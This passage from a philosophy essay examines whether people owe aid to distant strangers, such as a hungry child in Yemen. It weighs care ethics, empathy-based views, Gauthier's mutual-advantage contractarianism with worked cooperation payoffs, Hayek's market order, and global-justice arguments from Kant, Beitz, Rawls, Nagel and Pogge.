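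Neither corrected point of view gives equal weight to everyone a person might help. Hume looks at the person's narrow circle, and Smith's spectator approves of the patriot. When affections conflict, Smith thinks precise rules perhaps cannot settle the matter, and he leaves it to the spectator's judgement.

The second reading is a better account of what Hume and Smith meant, but it leaves them without an argument that the reader of the email owes the fifty dollars. Hume shows why we should judge people by the same standard wherever they live, and Smith shows why we may not sacrifice distant people for our own convenience. Neither shows that a person must give a foreigner's hunger the same weight as a neighbour's. That conclusion requires something like Singer's impartial principle.

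Hume's reason for the correction could perhaps extend further than he took it. If we adopt common standards because we keep meeting people in other situations, then a Norwegian who regularly talks to Yemenis may find it awkward to tell them that nobody needs to care whether they starve. But the two sides might also agree that each country should look after its own people, which would let them talk on reasonable terms while the Yemenis still went hungry.

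### Care and response

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, rejected universal principles as the basis of ethics in her book *Caring* (1984). She described caring as a relation in which one person attends closely to another and acts for her sake, and the other completes the relation by responding, as a baby does when she settles in her father's arms. Noddings concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not complete the relation unless she abandoned people she was already obliged to care for.

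A gift to a distant child usually lacks the response she describes, since the donor will probably never learn whether the child ate. It is less clear that the duty to help depends on that response. A woman who pulls an unconscious man out of a river and leaves before he wakes gets no response either, and she has still done what she ought to do.

In *Starting at Home* (2002), Noddings gave more weight to concern for distant people. She distinguished caring-for, which takes place face to face, from caring-about, the concern we can have for people we will never meet. In 1984 she had treated caring-about as too easy, a matter of sending a few dollars and feeling satisfied. She now saw it as an important source of our sense of justice, valuable when it helps create conditions in which people can care for one another. On this view, the reader of the email might have reason to support a clinic in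 Yemen where nurses can care for the child.

Virginia Held goes further in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), treating care as a value that can guide politics and relations between states, as well as a practice within families. She argues that people must care about one another at least a little, as fellow human beings, before they will respect one another's rights. That may be true of what motivates people, but the thin relation between fellow human beings faces the same doubt as Scanlon's "mutual recognition" when it is used to ground obligation.

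### Letting empathy set the strength of a duty

Michael Slote ties duties to fully developed human empathy and so gives extra weight to immediate needs. Unlike Noddings in 1984, he does not require a response from the other person, so distant people still have a claim on us, though usually a weaker one. In *Utilitarians are wrong, morality requires treating people unequally*, Slote defends a partialist tradition on which some favouring of family and neighbours is morally better than equal concern for all, and not merely permissible.

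Chappell discusses a test case in which some miners are trapped underground, and rescuing them would use up the money for safety devices that would save more miners in later years. Slote thinks anyone who prefers the devices shows a deficiency in empathy. Chappell replies that we should ask what the miners would choose if none of them knew which miner they were. If the rescue would save ten people and the devices thirty others, someone equally likely to be any of the forty has a one in four chance of surviving if we pay for the rescue and three in four if we pay for the devices. Slote could answer that this test leaves out what he thinks matters, which is that the trapped miners are in danger now.

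Chappell's other objection, that empathy might have turned out to favour people of one's own race, is more damaging. Slote at first accepted the risk, writing that his theory "may here be hostage to future biological and psychological research". He has since told Chappell that he no longer thinks sentimentalism is contingent in this way.

Peterson cites a 2009 brain-imaging study by Xiaojing Xu and colleagues that suggests empathy can be racially biased. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in empathy for pain, responded differently to people of the viewer's own race and people of another. Slote can reply that racially biased empathy is not fully developed. But then he needs a standard of full development that goes beyond how empathy normally works, and a standard strict enough to exclude a bias towards one's own race might also exclude a bias towards visible needs. Even if he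 showed that education can remove the racial bias but not the other, that would be a fact about what people can learn, and it would not explain why a visible need deserves more help.

### Overriding natural sympathy

Chappell does not want people to stop feeling more for those nearby. He proposes a virtue for imperfect people, which he calls abstract benevolence. When others need help more, a person with this virtue is disposed to let impartial reasons override or redirect the inclination to help whoever is most noticeable. He borrows Bertrand Russell's idea of "abstract sympathy", which at its fullest allows a person to be moved by statistics.

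Suppose a woman walks past a homeless shelter on her way to give money to a more effective charity abroad. Chappell thinks she should feel torn but still give abroad. If her sympathy were completely redirected, she would feel nothing as she passed the shelter. Choosing between two £20 notes leaves nothing to regret because both buy the same things, but people are not interchangeable in that way. The needs of the people in the shelter still matter, even though other needs outweigh them.

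Chappell also considers Mrs Jellyby, who neglects her children to help people in distant Africa in Dickens's *Bleak House*. Feeling terrible about the neglect would not excuse her. He places her fault in how she treats her children, not in her philanthropy. Impartial beneficence, as he defines it, applies only after a person has met her special obligations.

This is a good answer to the charge that impartial giving is callous. But it does not show that Slote is wrong about which need should take priority, because abstract benevolence counts as a virtue only if distant needs matter as much as near ones.

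### Bloom's objection and Peterson's reply

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy is a bad guide even with such corrections. Peterson summarises the case Bloom made in *The New Yorker* in 2013. When eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a narrow well in Texas in 1987, her rescue took more than two days, and donations poured in. The crisis in Darfur, which began in 2003, drew far less attention. Bloom also cites an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people in most cases gave more after reading about one child than about a group of eight. He adds that morality does not require empathy, since people with Asperger's syndrome have difficulty with it but still follow a moral code. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he recommends a more detached compassion, guided by reason.

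Peterson agrees that empathy can mislead us and is not enough for morality. But he thinks Bloom fails to separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, from emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling. We can hardly treat people well without understanding them. He cites a study in which people with high-functioning autism had trouble distinguishing accidental from intended harm. The study supports his case for cognitive empathy but does not show that morality requires shared feeling. His main argument for emotional empathy is that deep relationships, and so a good life, would be impossible without it. Bloom could accept this and still object to using empathy to decide where to send money.

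Peterson's larger aim is to show that concern can extend to distant people. Some statists argue that human empathy is too limited to support more than humanitarian aid across borders. Peterson replies that greater concern is clearly possible, because some people devote their lives to distant strangers. To show that such people must always be a small minority, he says, these statists would need evidence that the limit is fixed, since a behaviour can be widespread without being innate. He notes that children begin to adjust their empathy to social categories between the ages of three and nine, and that cultures differ widely in how people share money and punish cheats in economic games. The games did not measure empathy, as he acknowledges, so they show only that related behaviour varies.

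He also argues that a mature person would want her concern to extend further. Because she has learned to notice what her friends feel, she will tend to notice what outsiders feel too. She will also look for new relationships, since life is usually richer when it includes people from outside one's own village. This gives her a reason to make friends abroad, though she could make a few and still ignore the millions of people she will never meet.

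### Bringing distant people closer

Long before Hume, the Chinese philosopher Mengzi urged people to extend to others the concern they already feel for their own families. Hume's account suggests that we can make someone seem less foreign by pointing out resemblances, learning her language, getting to know her, or describing her life in what he calls "lively colours". For Hume, this would bring our feelings closer to a judgement that already corrects for distance. For Slote, it could also change the duty itself. If the reader sees the child in a live video from Yemen, her need becomes immediate and his duty to help her becomes stronger. The duty weakens again when he closes the window, even though she is just as hungry.

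## Obligation from mutual advantage

Two people who feel nothing for each other can still both gain by agreeing not to rob each other. Theorists of mutual advantage think moral rules are terms of this kind, which self-interested people would accept because each does better under them than with no agreement. If so, obligation doesn't depend on sympathy and need not fade with distance as sympathy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view contractarianism and traces it to Thomas Hobbes. Contractualism is a different view, which holds that we should treat people according to principles they could not reasonably reject.

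In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines life without government. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help, so everyone is afraid and would gain from peace. But nobody has good reason to disarm first, because the others might not follow. Hobbes concludes that people need a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and that without one, nothing is unjust. The reader of the email and the child in Yemen live under no common ruler, and she is no threat to him. Under Hobbes's theory, she therefore has no claim of justice against him.

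Hobbes also answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes says no group would knowingly take in such a person, so the fool has to rely on other people's mistakes. The philosopher David Gauthier developed this answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The thesis *Morals by Convention* explains that Gauthier follows Hobbes in asking whether it is reasonable to be *disposed* to keep agreements, but wants people to keep their agreements without a ruler to enforce them.

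### When it pays to keep an agreement

Suppose a Norwegian importer orders coffee from a grower in Yemen. The grower can send good beans or bad ones, and the importer can pay or not pay. If they care only about money, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer an honest deal to one in which both cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Gauthier and others thought the pattern reveals something important about morality.

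In Gauthier's example, two people each get 1/3 if neither cooperates and 2/3 if both do. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Gauthier then compares two kinds of people. A cheat does whatever is best for himself in each deal. A conditional cooperator, whom Gauthier calls a constrained maximiser, keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise looks after herself.

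Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators, and everyone meets one other person at random. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a cheat deceives a conditional cooperator he meets.

1. Without any cooperation, everyone gets 1/3.
2. A conditional cooperator meets another one half the time. With chance *p* they cooperate, and she gets 2/3 instead of 1/3. This adds 1/2 × *p* × 1/3 = *p*/6 to what she can expect.
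3. The other half of the time she meets a cheat. With chance *q* he takes her in, and she gets 0 instead of 1/3. This subtracts 1/2 × *q* × 1/3 = *q*/6.
4. A cheat meets a conditional cooperator half the time. With chance *q* he takes her in and gets 1 instead of 1/3. This adds 1/2 × *q* × 2/3 = *q*/3. When he meets another cheat, both get 1/3 as before.
5. So cooperating pays better when *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3. Multiplying by 6 gives *p* − *q* > 2*q*, or *p* > 3*q*.

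Conditional cooperators must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled by a cheat. If a share *r* of the population are conditional cooperators, then by the same steps *p*/*q* must be greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | *p* must be more than | Even if *p* = 1, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 × *q* | 47% |
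| 50% | 3 × *q* | 33% |
| 25% | 5 × *q* | 20% |
| 10% | 11 × *q* | 9% |

People are therefore less likely to benefit from being honest where few others are. If recognition is four times as likely as deception, cooperators do better than cheats only when more than a third of the population already cooperates. Below that level, people who copy whoever is doing best will start cheating, which makes cooperation even less beneficial.

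Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when a conditional cooperator mistakes an honest partner for a cheat and so doesn't cooperate with her. He still thinks the argument fails as a case for rational choice, because it may apply only to one rational person joining a population that simply follows rules. If everyone is choosing how to act, no one can treat the share of cooperators as fixed.

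Another objection is that once the good beans have arrived, the importer would do better not to pay. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. That is doubtful. I might benefit from becoming someone who always takes revenge, because people would then leave me alone, but it would not follow that each act of revenge was rational.

### Dealing with someone you cannot see

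Gauthier's argument requires people to be what he calls translucent, meaning that others can guess their intentions better than chance, but not perfectly. That is plausible in a village, where people know one another's faces, families and past conduct. But suppose the importer and the grower know each other only as usernames on a website. A conditional cooperator who can't tell honest traders from cheats is at least as likely to fall for a cheat as to make an honest deal, so *p* is no greater than *q*. If both are 1/2 and half the traders are honest, a cheat can expect a payoff of 1/2 and a conditional cooperator 1/3, the same as she would get by never trading.

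There are three familiar ways to repair this.

- **Reputation** makes it easier to tell people apart. If customer ratings raise *p* to 0.8 and lower *q* to 0.2, a conditional cooperator can expect about 0.43 and a cheat 0.40.
- **Contracts** change the payoffs. Cheating an honest partner gains 1/3 more than dealing honestly with her, so a court that always takes more than 1/3 from the cheat makes honesty pay better. If the court catches only half the cheats, it must take more than 2/3.
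- **Repeated trade** lets each side respond to what the other did last time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose the grower will never deal again with an importer who cheats her. Cheating gains him 1/3 once and loses him 1/3 on every later deal, so honesty pays if he expects more than one later deal.

None of these requires the traders to meet or like each other, but they work best for people who already trade. A grower with no ratings, no lawyer and one small order to offer may find that nobody will risk a first deal with her, even if she is honest.

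Beraldo and Sugden show in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* that cooperation can survive even between anonymous traders. In their model, people may decline to take part, and the reward for honest trade varies and sometimes exceeds the reward for cheating. When cheating becomes common, more people opt out, so cheats have fewer victims. This limits cheating even though traders don't recognise one another, but it doesn't protect people who have to trade.

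People also cooperate in one-off experiments where self-interest seems to favour cheating. Capraro and Halpern (2016) suggest in *Translucent Players* that cooperators act as if the other person might detect a change of plan. This habit may be reasonable in ordinary life, but it is a mistake between strangers who cannot observe each other. A theory that grounds obligation in self-interest cannot explain why someone who notices the mistake should keep cooperating.

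### People with nothing to offer

The importer has a reason to honour agreements with the grower because she can refuse to sell her coffee. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures without such power, living among us but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment" (quoted in Zagorac 2015, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*). He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

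Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. They deal with their masters, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights. So they are excluded because they lack power. Hume adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves as masters of this kind, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

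Distance leaves the child in Yemen with no more power over the reader of the email than Hume's creatures have over their masters, though she is not weak by nature as they are. Whatever he does or fails to do, she cannot make him feel her resentment. Hume leaves such people to the kindness of the strong. Zagorac argues that this protects them poorly, because people seldom act on such kindness outside their narrow circle, and most threats to vulnerable people come from inside it.

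Gauthier accepts similar exclusions in *Morals by Agreement*, where he says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. But he adapts a rule from John Locke to restrict how people may treat one another before they make any agreement. Nobody may better his own situation by worsening another person's, except to avoid becoming worse off through dealing with that person. Without this rule, masters could offer to free their slaves in return for some continuing service, and the slaves would accept. Once free, however, the former slaves would have no reason to keep the bargain.

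This rule forbids worsening someone's situation but does not require improving it. In Gauthier's example, a rich man feasts while a woman starves at his gate, and she may not even take the crumbs from his table if he would rather feed them to his birds. He has not made her worse off, because she would be just as hungry if he did not exist. By the same test, the person who deletes the email does not wrong the child. Gauthier's theory gives no preference to people nearby, since the woman at the gate has as little claim as the child in Yemen. One reply is that such poverty must come from earlier theft or coercion, but *Morals by Convention* objects that Gauthier's theory has no way to correct past wrongs.

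Some contractarians think the theory can protect more people than this. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that it can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects, and decent treatment for many animals. It could protect some people who have little to trade, since a mother with something to offer might refuse any terms that left out her disabled son. But his protection would then depend on her bargaining power, so a disabled orphan would have no such protection.

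*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that the theory *cannot* protect vulnerable people from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. A single possible case answers the first charge. For example, everyone in a town might refuse to trade with anybody who does not pay into a fund for people who cannot work. Traders would then pay out of self-interest, and the fund would help people who had nothing to offer. But without this custom, nobody would gain by being the first to pay. The theory allows both situations, so the second charge is correct.

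In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan named the two sides of this disagreement. Under justice as reciprocity, people have claims of justice only if they can contribute to cooperation. Subject-centred justice instead grounds those claims in characteristics such as the capacity to suffer or make plans, whether or not people can contribute. The duty to warn the woman in the bar was subject-centred in this sense. Impartial principles like Singer's also base obligations on a person's need rather than on what she can give back.

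*The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes Buchanan's main objection to reciprocity, which is that it provides no way to judge the framework for cooperation, although that framework determines who counts as a contributor. A man who cannot read is useful in a fishing village but may be unemployable in a city of offices. Similarly, if a rich country bans imports of Yemeni fish, a Yemeni fisherman has nothing to offer its citizens, although his skills have not changed. It would be odd if the ban also cancelled whatever they owed him. Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society but holds that any single principle is only one element of justice, so he can accept that reciprocity leaves some claims unexplained.

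### Hayek on strangers who share no aims

The strongest reply to these objections is that they overlook how exchange has improved relations between strangers. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek makes this case in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982). He calls the order that arises from a market a "catallaxy", after a Greek verb for exchanging that could also mean accepting someone into the community or turning an enemy into a friend.

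Hayek's argument starts from barter. He says that if cooperation required common aims, people with different aims would be bound to be enemies, because they would compete for the same means. Barter allows two people to help each other even if they agree only on who owns what and how ownership changes hands. The more their needs differ, the more they are likely to gain from trading. A grower and an importer help each other by trading even if the grower wants the money for a wedding and the importer disapproves of how much she spends on it, or never hears of it.

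Hayek thinks this also works between people who never deal with each other. A shoe manufacturer doesn't know that Jones needs shoes, but knows that dealers will buy a certain number at a certain price, and so Jones gets his shoes. Hayek accepts that many people find it repellent that mere money should hold mankind together. But he thinks nothing else connects the life of a European with events in Australia, Japan or Zaire, and that the interdependence of all human beings could not have come about otherwise.

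Hayek also argues that we cannot stretch the morality of a small group to cover millions of people. Members of a hunting band knew one another and worked for goals that everyone could see. A whole society has no such common goals, so a government would have to force them on people, which he thinks would lead to totalitarianism. Solidarity inside a group can also harm people outside it. Suppose barbers charge $3 in one city and $2 in another. A barber from the cheaper city could move to the other and charge $2.50, which would help him and his new customers. The local barbers may think he is betraying his trade, but Hayek thinks it would be unjust to stop him.

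He argues that we must learn to live by both the rules of the family and those of the wider order. In a passage from 1988, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The challenge of living successfully in modern society* (2022), he writes that applying the family's rules to the wider order would destroy it, and that always applying the wider order's rules to our families would crush them.

Hayek's account explains how people have peaceful and useful dealings with millions of strangers for whom they feel nothing, which sympathy and existing relationships do not explain. But sellers in a market respond only to people who can pay. If Jones is too poor to buy shoes, the manufacturer has no reason to make them for him. Hayek concedes that the market order does not ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones.

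### Whether a buyer owes a seller help

Suppose the importer and the grower have traded honestly for several years. He owes her the agreed price, and she owes him the beans he ordered. Neither may lie about the goods or use threats to get better terms. Then a flood destroys her trees, and she needs €500 to replant them.

If an importer makes €300 a year from a grower's coffee, expects to trade with her for three more years and can't find another grower as good, it pays him to give her anything less than €900 to help her recover from a flood, because he would otherwise lose that much profit. But if another grower offers the same coffee at the same price, he loses nothing by switching, and mutual advantage gives him no reason to help. In a competitive market there is usually another such grower, so the competition that protects buyers and sellers from bad terms also makes them easy to replace.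 In either case, mutual advantage gives him no reason to help the grower's neighbour, who lost her house in the same flood but never sold any coffee.

Gauthier's rule for sharing the gains from cooperation doesn't help the hungry woman either. Each person starts by claiming the most she could gain, and everyone then gives up as equal a share of that as possible. This prevents the importer from taking nearly all the gains just by bargaining harder. But the rule divides only what cooperation adds to what each person already has, so his wealth and her hunger don't affect the split.

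A market tie therefore creates a duty to deal honestly but no general duty to aid. Hayek agrees that it creates no general duty to aid, and he thinks it should not. He argues that when we widen the circle of people to whom we have moral duties, we must also reduce what we owe them. If we are to have the same enforceable duties towards everyone, then apart from special ties we can owe nobody more than we owe everybody. He thinks a duty to pursue the well-being of people whose circumstances we do not know would be "a psychological and intellectual impossibility". He concludes that in a society where all human beings have the same claims on us, those claims can only be against harmful actions.

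The argument about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the reader of the email doesn't need to know the child's circumstances if a charity's staff do. At most, it rules out aid by people who know too little. His argument about equal duties concerns what the law may enforce, and he distinguishes moral rules, which nobody enforces, from legal rules, which the state does. Someone could accept everything he says about the law and still think it wrong to delete the email.

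Hayek also accepts that governments may provide security against severe deprivation within a country, as long as they do so outside the market. His reason fits mutual advantage, since a person starting an uncertain career might rationally agree that everyone should insure against destitution. But a Norwegian is very unlikely to become a Yemeni, so this gives him little reason to insure Yemenis.

Another of Hayek's tests might reach further. He says the best society is the one we would choose if we knew that chance alone would decide our starting position in it. He applies this to a single society, but he also says that the market order includes nearly all mankind, so it is hard to see why the draw should not include being born in Yemen. People facing that draw would very probably want some provision for the destitute everywhere, much as Scott Alexander thinks people would agree to a common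 fund before they knew who they would be. However, someone who chooses without knowing who she is has no bargaining position to protect, and the test gives equal weight to everybody's prospects. Any duty to aid that follows from this test therefore rests on impartiality rather than mutual advantage.

*Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* proposes a compromise in which reciprocity limits duties of fair distribution but does not ground them. On this view, we can owe distant people something without first receiving a benefit from them. We have an unconditional duty to help set up fair global institutions, but no duty to share fairly on our own while others who could do so refuse. The fisherman would then have a complaint against the import ban, which he lacks under a strict theory of reciprocity. The duty to help set up fair institutions also goes well beyond self-interest, since a rich country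 may gain nothing from them. Whether world trade already creates duties of distributive justice is a separate question.

Trade, then, requires a stranger to be predictable but not familiar. The importer may know nothing about the grower's religion or family, but he needs to know whether she keeps her word. He can learn this from common weights and measures, an inspector both sides trust or a record of past sales, even if she remains a stranger to him. If he grew fond of her over time, he might replant her trees at a loss, but he would do so out of friendship or kindness, because the terms of their trade don't require it.

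## Obligation from shared institutions and world trade

The importer and the grower trade under rules that neither of them wrote. Customs law affects what the grower can sell the importer, and property law settles who owns her land. Some philosophers think that people who live under common rules, or who affect one another without having any, owe each other fair rules. They call this a duty of justice to distinguish it from charity, which a hungry person can ask for but not demand as a right.

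### Kant on a round earth

An early version comes from Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), which he insists is about right, not philanthropy. He argues that because the earth is a sphere, people cannot spread out forever and must eventually tolerate one another, and that originally nobody had more right than anyone else to any part of it. He also thinks war will follow if two people or two states can affect each other while no law governs them both, so they ought to bring their dealings under law. Besides the law within states and the law between them, he proposes a law of world citizenship, now usually called cosmopolitan right. According to *Kant's Cosmopolitan Law*, it treats individuals as citizens of the earth, whatever their nationality.

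Its demands are modest. A foreigner who arrives peacefully may offer to trade or to join the society, and the locals may not treat her as an enemy. She has no right to stay as a guest, and they may turn her away unless that would be fatal for her. This exception would help the refugee whom Goodin compares to a patient without a doctor, but none of these rules help the child in Yemen, who hasn't travelled to another country.

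Kant also used this right to condemn European conquest. He says that Europeans counted the inhabitants of America and the Cape as nothing when they arrived, and that they brought soldiers into India under the pretence of establishing trading posts. He thought China and Japan were wise to restrict such visitors. Cosmopolitan right therefore does more to protect distant people from us than to give them a share of what we have. It doesn't require affection. *Normative Foundations of Kant's Cosmopolitan Right* quotes a later work in which Kant describes a community of all nations that is "peaceful, even if not friendly".

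### Beitz's argument from world trade

Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, asks for much more. He starts from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing rules for their society without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs, a situation he calls the original position. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would accept economic inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the worst off, a rule he calls the difference principle.

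Rawls applied these principles within a single society, which he assumed was more or less self-sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* reports that many commentators found this restriction inconsistent, since the country a person is born in is as much a matter of luck as her class. Beitz objects that societies are not self-sufficient.

1. Principles of justice apply wherever social activity produces benefits or burdens that would not exist without it.
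2. World trade and investment produce large benefits and burdens of this kind, and international institutions affect who gets them.
3. So principles of justice apply to the world economy, and national borders don't mark their limits.
4. People choosing those principles in the original position must therefore not know which country they belong to.
5. If Rawls is right about what people would choose for one society, they would choose the same principles for the world.
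6. So the difference principle applies worldwide.

Suppose that the poorest Norwegians live on €25,000 a year and the poorest Yemenis on €500 under present trade rules, but would live on €24,000 and €1,500 under alternative rules. Norway should keep the present rules if it applies the difference principle only to Norwegians, but the alternative rules are better if the principle applies worldwide. Beitz applies it to people rather than countries, so on his view inequality within Yemen would also be unjust if it kept the world's poorest people poorer than they need be.

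Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, but premise 1 doesn't require that everyone cooperate willingly or gain. Beitz gives the example of the ancient Greek city. Its slaves did not choose to take part and may have been no better off for it, but we can still ask whether the city treated them justly.

Beitz argues that a poor country with a single export crop can't freely opt out of world trade, even though Albania and Cambodia had withdrawn from it. Leaving would ruin such a country, so it has to accept terms that stronger countries set. Others object that the world has no common government and little sense of community, but he replies that both could change and that only a permanent obstacle would defeat the ideal. People could also support fair global rules while keeping their loyalties to smaller groups.

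The argument is less convincing about how much trade is enough to create an obligation. Two countries that exchange a few shiploads of fish a year share benefits that would not otherwise exist, but it would be surprising if that alone obliged them to arrange their economies to benefit the poorest person in either.

Beitz later stopped relying on trade. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, explains that Beitz came to worry that tying justice to existing interaction arbitrarily favours the status quo. From 1983 Beitz based the global original position on moral personality, the capacity to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. The child in Yemen has this capacity whether or not her country trades with anyone. This removes the problem of how much trade is enough, but it makes the basis of the obligation impartial.

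### Limiting full justice to the state

Rawls rejected the global difference principle in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), but he accepted a duty to assist "burdened societies", whose history and circumstances prevent them from supporting decent institutions. The duty ends once such a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still much poorer than its neighbours. He imagines two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks taxing it to benefit the second would be unacceptable.

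Rawls's example is persuasive for countries that chose their own paths, but less so for citizens born after the choice. Rawls also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its own political culture. Abizadeh objects that this view ignores how much foreign powers and institutions shape that culture.

Thomas Nagel limits justice in a different way in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to act in their name, as though they were joint authors of those laws. Nagel thinks this combination entitles citizens to a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. A state also enforces its immigration laws against foreigners, but not in their name, so on his view it owes them no such justification. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes the resulting division, in which egalitarian duties hold only between fellow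 citizens and humanitarian duties hold between all persons. So a Norwegian must help relieve the Yemeni child's hunger, but doesn't have to justify being far richer than her family.

Andrea Sangiovanni also thinks that only members of the same state owe one another equality, but he doesn't think coercion is the reason. In a 2007 article he imagines that a terrorist attack destroys a state's means of enforcing its laws, but its citizens keep obeying them. It seems absurd that they would then stop owing one another a fair distribution. He argues again in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* (2015) that equality can be required without coercion.

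Sangiovanni grounds the duty in reciprocity. A surgeon can earn a high income and keep it because other residents pay taxes and obey the law, which maintains the police, the courts and a stable system of property. He thinks she owes them a more equal share of what the system makes possible as a fair return, but doesn't owe this to people abroad who do nothing to maintain the system.

*Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (Heaney, 2016) accepts the principle but argues that it leads to egalitarian obligations between countries too. The factual basis for this is plausible, since a state can protect property more easily when its neighbours respect its borders, honour its contracts and help to keep its currency stable. But these contributions are smaller than those of the surgeon's fellow residents, so they may justify only a smaller return.

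### What justice presupposes and what it demands

Abizadeh thinks that many arguments for limiting justice to the state confuse different kinds of condition. An existence condition has to hold before any demand of justice arises. A constitutive condition is part of what justice consists in, and an instrumental condition is a means of achieving it. In a criminal trial, for example, an accusation is an existence condition, because nobody has a claim to a fair trial until someone accuses them. An impartial hearing is part of what a fair trial is, and a courthouse is a means of holding one. If a town has no courthouse, the accused still has a claim to a trial, and the town should hold it somewhere else.

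Samuel Freeman, a follower of Rawls, argues that there are no global principles of distributive justice because the world has no "basic structure", Rawls's term for the main institutions that assign rights and divide the gains from cooperation. Abizadeh replies that, on Rawls's own reasoning, those institutions are a means of achieving justice rather than a precondition for its principles to apply. Rawls thought a society needed them because a long series of fair deals can produce an unfair situation. Suppose that in a Yemeni valley each grower, in a bad year, sells her storehouse to the same merchant at a fair price. After ten years he owns them all, and growers have to accept whatever he offers for their beans. These later deals are unfair even though nobody cheated. According to Abizadeh, people who interact without institutions to prevent this have a claim to have them created.

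If Abizadeh is right, the duty of honest dealing that mutual advantage supports is incomplete, because honest dealing can't stay fair unless institutions maintain fair background conditions. Abizadeh's argument is also a good answer to the claim that there are no global duties of justice because the world lacks fair cooperation. That claim would excuse people most easily where they treat one another worst.

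Abizadeh makes the same complaint about Sangiovanni, who he thinks treats the provision of public goods as a condition for justice to exist, when it may be something that justice demands. The objection is weaker here, because Sangiovanni holds that people owe a return for what others have contributed, and that duty cannot exist until someone has contributed. Abizadeh could still ask why returning contributions is the only source of egalitarian duties.

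Abizadeh objects that Nagel's theory rewards bad behaviour. If a state owes justice only to people it coerces in their own name, a tyrant can escape its demands by no longer claiming to rule on his subjects' behalf. Nagel says that even colonial rulers expected their subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests, so in a sense they ruled in their subjects' name. Abizadeh answers that if the condition means anything, some cases of pure force must fail it. Course notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise a similar puzzle about monarchies, whose subjects have less responsibility for the laws than citizens of a democracy. Nagel can still condemn the tyrant for violating human rights, but it is odd that the tyrant's subjects couldn't also complain about how he divides the country's wealth.

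Michael Blake argues that states owe economic equality only to people they coerce, because coercion restricts autonomy and needs a special justification. Abizadeh points out that states also coerce foreigners on a vast scale, by keeping them out. Many people sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross a border, so this coercion clearly affects their prospects. Blake replies that keeping someone out and governing her life are different kinds of coercion that need different justifications. That is reasonable, but he still has to explain why keeping a poor worker away from well-paid jobs never requires concern for how much poorer it makes her.

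### Harm through global rules

Beitz and his critics disagree about how to share the gains from common institutions. Thomas Pogge thinks rich countries have a simpler duty, to stop harming the poor and to compensate them for harm already done. When someone asked on a public philosophy website whether philosophy could convince people of a duty to the distant poor, Pogge (2005) answered that few people had been moved by arguments like Singer's. He suggested questioning the assumption that we relate to the global poor mainly as potential helpers.

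Pogge argues that today's wealth and poverty emerged from a single history that included slavery, genocide and colonialism, so people in rich countries may not be entitled to all the advantages they were born with. He also argues that rich governments design and impose the current rules on trade, investment and intellectual property in their citizens' name, and that those citizens owe compensation to the extent that the rules keep people poor.

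In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge gives the example of a group that seizes power in a country by force. Other countries generally recognise its right to sell the country's oil and to borrow money that later governments must repay. This makes coups more profitable, and the money pays for the weapons that keep the group in power. Foreign buyers get a secure title to the oil, while most of the people who live above it may get nothing.

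If a rule like this contributes to the Yemeni child's hunger, the fifty dollars is partly compensation, and the reader of the email can't dismiss it as optional generosity. But it is hard to decide what counts as harm. Pogge compares existing rules with fairer ones that rich countries could feasibly adopt, so by his standard the existing rules can harm poor people even while extreme poverty falls. Suppose poverty in some region has fallen from 12 million people to 10 million, but would have fallen to 4 million under fairer rules. By Pogge's comparison, the existing rules keep 6 million people poor. Gauthier would compare the existing rules with having no dealings at all, and might find no harm.

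Pogge's comparison makes sense if the poor are already entitled to rules that meet their basic needs. But someone who sees rich countries only as potential helpers would deny that entitlement, so the duty not to harm depends on a prior claim about justice. The comparison also requires estimating what would happen under rules nobody has tried.

### From the sewing room to the shop

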